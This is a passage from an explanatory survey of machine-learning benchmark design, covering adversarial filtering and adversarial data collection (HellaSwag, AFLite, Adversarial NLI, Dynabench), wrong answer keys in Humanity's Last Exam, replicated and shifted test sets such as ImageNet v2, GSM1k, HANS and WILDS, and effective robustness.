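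| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each ending shuffled | 60.4% |

Even the result in the last row is better than that of the best earlier model, which had seen everything in the right order. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

A better filter would not have fixed SWAG, because a filter can only select from the endings the generator produces. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on SWAG's generated endings with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The old language model wrote so differently from people that no selection of its endings could hide the difference. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model from OpenAI, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

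HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. After filtering, BERT still picked the real WikiHow ending about 35% of the time when endings were one sentence long, 40% at two sentences and 50% at three, because a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a mistake. These mistakes also help people, who scored 93.5% on the two-sentence WikiHow questions but only 60% on the shorter video captions. The captions needed several rounds of human checking before people could answer them reliably. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for the WikiHow questions.

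On HellaSwag's final 70,000 questions, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that reaching the human level would take a single graphics chip a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. The test was saturated by March 2023, less than four years after it came out, when OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4.

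HellaSwag lasted much longer than SWAG, which suggests that the strength of the generator and the filter matters a lot. The designers also tested this directly by filtering the WikiHow questions with a smaller BERT. The larger BERT, which has three times as many parameters, then scored 63%. They expected models to solve the test eventually and proposed building a new one each time with the best models available. They did not know whether a model that solved HellaSwag would have acquired common sense or found patterns too subtle for BERT, and GPT-4's score alone does not answer that.

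### AFLite: removing predictable items

SWAG's method needs a large supply of replacement answers. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, can shrink any existing dataset of labelled items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it as follows:

1. Train a strong model, such as RoBERTa, on about a tenth of the data, and set that tenth aside.
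2. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part.
4. Give each item i a predictability score, p̃(i) = correct predictions of i / all predictions of i, counting only splits in which i was held out.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a set threshold, and repeat with what is left.

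An item that was held out 50 times and predicted correctly 45 times has a score of 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it would be a candidate for removal. The procedure ends when too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with three different adversary models. In each row of the table, the models were trained and tested on the filtered data.

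| Adversary model | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SNLI) | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM, an older model | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

The strictest filter cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but the smaller size is not why scores fell, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 items chosen at random. Repeating the filtering also mattered. RoBERTa scored 72.1% when the same number of items was removed in a single pass with one model.

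It is harder to establish what the removed items had in common. A linear classifier can do little reasoning of its own, but it works from RoBERTa's representation of an item, which may already reflect some real understanding. An item can therefore be predictable because it contains a shortcut or because RoBERTa has learned the skill being tested. The ten-point drop in human accuracy also suggests that some sound easy items were lost, a possibility that Le Bras and colleagues accept.

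The best evidence in the AFLite paper that filtering removes shortcuts comes from HANS, a separate test that includes sentence pairs that share many words although one does not follow from the other, so word overlap is a poor guide. A model trained on a moderately filtered SNLI scored 46.3% on one group of these pairs, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, which was three times as large. The two models were about equal on most of the other outside tests. The benefit was smaller for photographs. On a hard outside test, a model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full collection.

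### ImageNet-A: photographs that a classifier misses

That outside test was ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded images of 200 kinds of object from sites where users label their own pictures. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, then classified ten crops of each image. The team kept an image only if every crop produced a wrong answer and neither version gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, at most 15 times in the shortlist. Graduate students then chose clear images with only one possible label.

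For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering them with the classifiers left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452. The students picked 80 of these. The full test has 7,500 images.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. The students scored about 90% on it, and ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard photographs of the same objects. Many errors occurred because classifiers relied on the background or a single feature. For example, they labeled photographs "hummingbird" when there was only a feeder, and "nail" when there was only wood.

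Three other models also failed on most of the images, so the weaknesses were widely shared and largely not quirks of ResNet-50. A larger ResNet scored 6.1%, the best variant with a modified internal structure 22.4%, and a vision Transformer, whose design is quite different, 28.2%. By 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, had reached 77%.

ImageNet-A can show that a weakness exists and whether a newer model still has it, but the score does not estimate how often a classifier fails in normal use. The 80 dragonflies are about 0.1% of the photographs the team started with, and the team picked them because classifiers failed on them.

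### People as the adversary

People can also write new items designed to make a model fail. A forerunner was Adversarial SQuAD, which Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. SQuAD is a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. If the question asked about a quarterback in a Super Bowl, the added sentence might name another quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". The average score of 16 models, measured by overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%.

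Jia and Liang's distracting sentences followed a pattern, so a model could learn to ignore them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gave crowd workers more freedom and let them test each attempt against a model. A worker received a short passage and one of the three SNLI labels, wrote a hypothesis to match, and immediately saw the model's answer and probabilities. If the answer was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed error.

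One passage contrasted melee weapons, which are for close combat, with ranged weapons. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this sentence as following from the passage, although the sentence contradicts the passage.

The first adversary was BERT. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on all the data collected so far and used it as the next adversary. The second and third rounds each used a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random each time to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The test sets contain only confirmed model errors, split equally among the three labels, so random guessing scores 33%. The table shows results for three models trained on the data from all rounds and on older datasets.

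| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Models that seemed to have nearly solved the task on SNLI were thus wrong about half the time. Training on the new data did help, since BERT had scored 28.9% on round 2 before that training. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the writers' habits. On items by people who had contributed nothing to the training set, RoBERTa's overall score was 49.7%, four points lower than on the full test.

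Nie and colleagues saw the procedure as a way to avoid saturation, since a new round could start whenever models caught up. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website, run at first by Facebook AI. Visitors or paid workers tried to fool a current model, saw its answer immediately and explained why they thought it had failed. Other people checked the successful attempts. The site opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

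Each task adapted the method. In a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, writers worked against two models with different architectures, to make the items less specific to either. For sentiment analysis, some workers edited real product reviews and others wrote from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the organisers used analysts they had trained instead of crowd workers, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a later version of the platform and lists further uses, including detecting hate expressed through emoji and answering questions about images. Some groups had so far used only the platform's leaderboard and model-testing service, and had not collected data there.

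Dynabench also scored models by the share of attempts in which people fooled them. For Adversarial NLI, this rate, counting only confirmed errors, fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third. Unlike accuracy on a filtered test set, this rate includes the attempts that the model got right. But it depends on who writes the examples, and Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find far more errors than crowd workers.

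### Does the adversary model get a fair test?

The Adversarial NLI scores suggest that a test written to fool one model may put that model at a disadvantage when it is compared with others. RoBERTa led BERT by 16 points on the round written to fool BERT, but by less than one point on the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which none of the rounds were written to fool, came second on SNLI and round 1 but first on rounds 2 and 3.

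In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter only the test items of four existing datasets. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, then scored all 18 on every filtered test. Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all the models. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model as the adversary.

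However, the ranking of the models changed with the adversary. When a model was its own adversary, it almost always fell several places and never rose. A leaderboard built on such a test would penalise whichever model its designers chose as the adversary, along with other versions of that model.

Some of the changes in ranking are noise. Phang and colleagues point out that after the strictest filtering of MultiNLI, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On two harder multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied. Noise can't explain why each model consistently did worse on items filtered using that same model.

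HellaSwag seems to be a counterexample, since BERT was both its filter and its best-scoring model. But BERT was also well ahead of most of its rivals at the time, so filtering may have reduced its lead without moving it out of first place. There was no unfiltered version of HellaSwag to check this against.

### Difficulty and validity

Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* raises the more basic objection that finding items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each missing 100 of 1,000 items, with no missed item in common. On a test made from the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 100%. A developer can therefore improve a model's leaderboard rank without reducing its overall error rate, by making its errors differ from those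 of the model used to select the items, for instance by avoiding the data that model was trained on.

Filtering also removes items that test skills the adversary model already has. If the adversary model handles negation well, few items about negation survive, and a later model that handles negation badly loses few points. A reading test should cover all the skills reading requires, including those that current models have.

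*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) measured how far trying to fool a model changes the questions people write. The study randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions. All three saw the same Wikipedia passages, and 984 workers took part over the whole study. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the presence of a model and the bonus for fooling it.

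Workers trying to write questions that BERT would get wrong asked fewer about people and dates, which BERT probably answered well, and more that required working with numbers. A few broke the rules by writing puzzles about the numbers printed in the passage. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes the same tendency in Adversarial NLI, where writers explored at first and then settled on the kinds of reasoning that their particular target model got wrong.

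The experiment's main purpose was to test whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones, and mostly they didn't. The team trained some models on ordinary questions and others on the same number of questions that had fooled BERT. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on three earlier adversarial tests after training on the adversarial questions. But on nine of 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those nine the difference exceeded 10 points. DROP, one of the few datasets on which adversarial training tended to give better results, was itself adversarial.

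Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced, including those that had not fooled the model. This usually worked better than training only on questions that had fooled it. So at least part of the harm came from selecting those questions, which adversarial tests rely on. These results are about training, and a question that makes poor training material can still reveal a real weakness. But they do show that doing well on adversarial questions and doing well on questions from other sources are partly separate abilities.

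Defenders of the method have several replies. Kiela and colleagues argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that will interact with people in critical settings, and a test of the worst case need not be representative. Using several different adversary models should also spread the penalty. The ImageNet-A results show that items selected because a model got them wrong can expose weaknesses common to many designs. One round may also be too few, and Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 study led by Eric Wallace in which models trained on data from many successive rounds performed better.

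These solutions work best for finding faults and are less useful for a leaderboard, which readers usually take as a ranking of general ability. Using several adversaries also still reduces coverage, because items that all of them answer correctly are removed. Bowman and Dahl would keep conventional tests for routine comparison, with harder and more carefully checked items. They also suggest occasional contests that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Each system then faces its own adversaries, which removes the unfairness that Phang and colleagues found.

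### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

A model can also be marked wrong on an item because the answer key is wrong. Adversarial filtering keeps these items along with the hard ones, because it selects items only by whether the model's answer matches the key.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models always miss those 50. If the models also miss 20% of the 950 sound questions, filtering keeps 190 sound questions and 50 bad ones. The test now has 240 questions, and 21% of them are wrong, up from 5% before filtering. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys among the candidates and m is the share of sound questions that models miss, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

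w / (w + (1 − w)·m)

| Sound questions that models miss | Questions kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 5% | about 98 | 51% |
| 1% | about 60 | 84% |

Tests built from items that current models get wrong become worse as models improve, even if the question writers are as careful as before. On the 240-question test, a model that knew every answer would score 79%, and a model could score higher only by making the same mistakes as the answer key.

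The assumption that models always miss wrongly keyed questions is slightly too strong, since a model may guess the wrong key or share the writer's misconception. But data collection for Adversarial NLI showed a very similar effect. Nie and colleagues recorded how often the model disagreed with the writer, and how often other people then confirmed that the model was wrong.

| Round | Model disagreed with writer | Confirmed model errors | Share of disagreements not confirmed |
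|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

Confirmed errors fell by more than half after the first round as the adversary improved. Unconfirmed errors fell only from about 11% of all items to 9%, so they made up a growing share of the apparent errors. Some of these items were probably ambiguous rather than mislabeled. Without the human check, about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds would have been doubtful.

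Sentences altered automatically by programs need even more checking. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used eight such methods to build a test and had five people validate each candidate. For sentiment analysis, its quality checks removed about 86% of the altered sentences that had appeared to fool a model.

AFLite also tends to keep items with disputed labels, even in datasets that people had already checked. Each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI has labels from five people, at least three of whom agree. Phang and colleagues found that when AFLite used a stronger adversary model, the five agreed less on the items that remained. Some of these items may be mislabelled and others may be open to more than one reading, so scoring against a single right answer is a poor way to judge a model on them. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's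 answers divide.

Designers can reduce the number of wrong answer keys by checking answers after filtering, when fewer questions remain and errors make up a larger share of them. In the example where models miss 5% of the sound questions, reviewers who catch four out of five wrong keys would still leave 10 wrong keys among about 58 questions, or 17%. Reviewers have to catch a larger share of the errors as models improve, and this is hardest for questions that only a few specialists can answer.

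### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of academic knowledge, in January 2025. Specialists from many fields submitted questions with short, checkable answers, and the organisers tested each one on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. After corrections and removals, the test has 2,500 questions.

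The models missed roughly 19% of the questions the specialists tried on them, which is close to the second row of the table of wrong answer keys. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys that no model matched, those attempts would have made up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. This estimate is rough because many attempts were revisions of the same question. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

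In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take about 4 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and hardly counts as part of the Earth. The organisers' review found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% across the whole exam. The 29% and 18% estimates differ partly because the two reviews were not equally strict about contestable answers, but even 18% is high for a test meant to separate the best models.

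A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewed all 2,500 questions. It certified about 1,800 of them, many only after repairs, and listed the other 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Some of the exam's apparent difficulty therefore came from errors in its questions and answers.

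At the exam's launch, all the models scored below 10%. The filter guaranteed low scores for the models used in it, but DeepSeek-R1, which was not used, reached only about 9%, so the difficulty was not specific to the filtering models. By February 2026, Google was reporting 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without search or other tools. A rise of that size reflects real progress, because wrong answer keys can't explain why a model starts getting questions right. Wrong keys matter more near the top of the scale. If 15% of them are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and small differences between models near that level could depend on which of the exam's errors they reproduce.

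## Replicated and shifted test sets

Adversarial tests start from a model's errors, but researchers can also change the test data in two ways without looking at any model's answers. A replication uses new items made by the same procedure as the original test. If models do much worse on the new items, they may have fitted the old ones through repeated tuning or contamination. A deliberate shift changes one property of the items, such as the hospital a scan comes from, and keeps the task the same. A drop in scores suggests that the models relied on that property.

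Following an old recipe exactly is hard, and so is changing only one property. Most disputes about these tests are about what else changed.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, developers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test images for about ten years. To find out whether this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. They divided any drop in accuracy into three parts:

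old accuracy − new accuracy = effect of tuning on the old items + difference between the two data sources + sampling luck

Sampling luck is small, at most about one percentage point either way for 10,000 images. The difficulty is telling the other two parts apart.

For ImageNet, the team collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded during a similar period. Crowd workers saw 48 images at a time, a mix of new candidates and original ImageNet pictures, and selected those that showed a named object. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency. The team then chose ten new images per class with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students labelled 2,000 new images from the same collection as the original dataset.

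Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points
- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If later models had mostly fitted the old test images, their gains would have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out overfitting that causes about the same drop in every model's accuracy.

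### Why the new images were harder

The team also built two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using different rules for choosing images. All the images had correct labels.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original ImageNet images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
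| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A small change in data cleaning therefore moved scores by 14 points, about as much as the full range of scores among the convolutional networks tested, excluding the oldest. The first row remained puzzling, because the original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 and the matched images should have been about equally easy.

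Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching of images by selection frequency. With only about ten workers per image, selection frequency is a noisy measurement. An image that half of all workers would select gets seven or more votes out of ten 17% of the time. The Flickr pool contained many such mediocre images, and those that scored high by chance entered the new test set as matches for ImageNet images that really were clear.

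In the study's simplified model, where n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended selection frequencies and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The parameters α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. With α = β = 2, the share resembling the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers per image and 9% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, so the replacements were harder. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. An error in the replication therefore caused about two thirds of the apparent failure to generalise. Designers can avoid this error by measuring difficulty again with new annotators after selecting the items.

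### Kaggle's second set of answers

Kaggle competitions avoid the matching problem. Competitors submit answers for a whole test set, but Kaggle publishes scores for only one part of it during the competition and uses the other part to decide the winner. Kaggle usually divides the items at random, so a submission that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). They found little or no overfitting overall. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy, far below the worst case in the theory of repeated submissions.

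Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. In a competition on decoding brain activity, the public and private test sets contained recordings from different people, which made the private set a shifted test. Another competition had only 400 public and 100 private test items. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that differences between data sources may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

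They did not study whether rankings held. Hundreds of teams often have nearly equal scores, so noise alone can move a team many places. Kaggle also kept the answers secret, which is a much easier setting than a public benchmark whose questions and answers may both end up in training data. For generative models, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage and contamination as the central problem.

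### GSM1k

The best-known replication for language models is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI published in 2024. It imitates GSM8K, a public set of short word problems in school mathematics with numerical answers. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The team matched these to GSM8K by how often people solved them, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

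The first version of the study reported drops of up to 13 points. A later version reduced the maximum to 8 points, the figure that *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K items tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. The correlation was only moderate, so memorisation was probably not the whole explanation. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

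Nearly all the ImageNet models had learned from the same training images, and their scores dropped by similar amounts. With GSM8K, the drop depended on who had built the model, so a GSM8K leaderboard could rank a worse model above a better one.

More recently, however, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. This is weaker evidence than a replication, because it comes from score trends across many models and not from matched problems. Neither method shows whether models would do equally well on other kinds of mathematics. Testing that requires a shifted test set, which changes the type of question.

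### Breaking a shortcut on purpose

Some shifts target a particular shortcut. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS, the word-overlap test from the AFLite study, in 2019. In ordinary inference data, a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise usually follows from it. In HANS, every hypothesis reuses its premise's words, but only half of the hypotheses follow. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor."

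HANS showed that models trained on MultiNLI relied heavily on overlap. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't follow, BERT got only 4% to 16% right, depending on the type of sentence, while guessing would have given 50%. After McCoy and his colleagues added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the models mostly stopped failing. So it is easy to train for a test of one known shortcut, but models that improve this way may still use others.

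Compositional splits hold out combinations of familiar parts. SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, asks a model to translate commands such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions. With a random split, small neural networks trained on SCAN got more than 99% right. In another split, the training set included "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appeared in all kinds of commands. The best network then got about 1% right on commands such as "jump twice". On a split that held out long action sequences, the best result was about 21%.

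COGS (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, does something similar with English sentences and formal representations of their meaning. A noun such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Models scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and 16% to 35% on the new combinations.

Later work showed that the low scores of 2018 and 2020 were not a permanent limit of neural networks. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a standard Transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, such as how the network encodes word positions. The ordinary test had not shown that these settings mattered. In 2022 researchers at Google solved at least 99% of SCAN's length split with a large language model and 14 worked examples, by having it break each command into simpler ones. But the language model had also trained on vast amounts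 of text and code, so it is much less clear what in the split was new to it.

### Changes of place, angle and style

Other shifts imitate changes that a deployed system might meet. For ObjectNet (2019), crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions about the background, the camera angle and the object's rotation. A chair might lie on its back on a bed. On the object types that also occur in ImageNet, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. They had learned from photographs in which objects mostly appear in typical places and positions. Ali Borji showed in 2020 that cropping the pictures closely around the object recovered part of the loss, so clutter in the scene had also lowered the scores.

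WILDS (2021) collects ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. In one, models trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals were tested on slides from another hospital. They scored 93% on new slides from the training hospitals and 70% on slides from the other hospital. In another dataset, models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Their score for recognising species fell from 47 to 31 (out of 100) when the cameras were in new places.

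Such a drop can also occur because the new hospital's slides are harder for everyone to read. WILDS checked this where possible by training a second model on data from the new places. If that model does well there, difficulty can't explain the first model's drop. ObjectNet has no training set, so it doesn't allow the same check.

Test sets can also vary the artistic style of images. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and other depictions of 200 kinds of ImageNet object. Texture is a poor guide to what these images show, so models that recognise shapes have an advantage.

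### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues found that the straight lines Recht and colleagues had seen were common. They compared scores on original and shifted tests for many kinds of model, using datasets that included several image datasets from WILDS. In most cases the original score closely predicted the shifted score, whatever the model's design, training time or amount of training data. They called this pattern "accuracy on the line".

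Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple way in which such a line can arise. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to each accuracy converts it to the probit scale, where it rises linearly with skill. If two tests differ only in μ and σ, plotting models' transformed scores on one test against their transformed scores on the other therefore gives a straight line. If σ is also the same, every model's transformed score is lower on the harder test by the same amount. The table shows the effect of a drop of 0.35, chosen to fit the results on the new ImageNet images.

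| Model | Old accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 23.2% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.6% | 72.2% |

One number accounts for nearly all of the change in accuracy. The fit shows that better models can lose fewer points on a harder test without being especially resistant to the shift. It doesn't prove that each image has a single difficulty, which Recht and colleagues offer only as a plausible model.

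The line provides a baseline for recognising models that do have it. Effective robustness is a model's score on the shifted test minus the score predicted from its accuracy on the original test:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

where β is the line fitted to a set of standard models. A model that scores 72.3% on ImageNet should score about 60% on the new images. If it scores 66%, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model that scores 72% there after scoring 83% on ImageNet has none, although its shifted score is higher.

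Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the effective robustness measure in 2020. They tested 204 ImageNet models and found that few had much effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but training models to resist artificial changes, such as added noise, rarely did.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the line, with only a weak relationship for the tumour slides in WILDS and for some kinds of artificial image noise. In an extreme example, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices made in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS sentences that swapped subject and object. The MultiNLI scores didn't reveal this difference because models can do equally well on MultiNLI whether or not they use word overlap.

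### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the Ladder and the Kaggle study, bases his defence of benchmarks on results like these. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings are a benchmark's main scientific product because they often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures rarely do. If one model scores 83% on ImageNet and another scores 75%, we can't predict their scores on a different dataset, but we can expect the first to score higher there too.

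Hardt's strongest evidence is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images that he co-created to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. He and his co-author trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their improvements over AlexNet, the 2012 model that made neural networks popular for image classification, were also similar.

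The experiment retrains each design on the new data, so it shows that ImageNet rankings were a good guide to which designs work well, but not that a finished model, trained once on ImageNet, keeps its rank on unfamiliar images. Even after retraining, better ImageNet models don't consistently do better on some practical image tasks.

Hardt notes that rankings are less stable on benchmarks with many different tasks, because adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. He considers today's benchmarks broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His main concern about language models is that they no longer learn from the same data.

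### Giving every model the same practice

A language model trained on thousands of exam-style questions may score higher than one trained on almost none, even if the second would learn more from the same material. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt called this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the developer doesn't need to use the test items. It isn't cheating either, since developers have good reason to train models on tasks that people care about.

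"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared models trained with similar amounts of computation and found that those released after November 2023 scored clearly higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones. After every model was trained further on the same task-specific examples, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of the apparent progress per unit of computation had come from better preparation for those kinds of questions.

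In 2025 Hardt, Dominguez-Olmedo and Guanhua Zhang applied the same procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more after the extra training than before. This suggests that unequal preparation causes some of the instability in language-model rankings, and that the regularity of the ImageNet years can be partly restored.

However, the procedure measures how well a model does after a fixed amount of practice, which an ordinary test does not. This is useful to someone who plans to adapt the model, but most people use a model as its developer supplies it, and for them the better-prepared model really is better at the task. An evaluator also needs permission to train the model, which developers of the leading models offer only in limited forms or not at all. The results depend on the practice data, which may suit some models more than others.

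### What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

HANS, SCAN and WILDS are out of distribution relative to training sets that anyone can inspect. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether or how a test differs from that data.

OpenAI trained its image model CLIP on captioned pictures from the internet. It compared CLIP with a conventional classifier that had the same ImageNet accuracy, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

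| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet images | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

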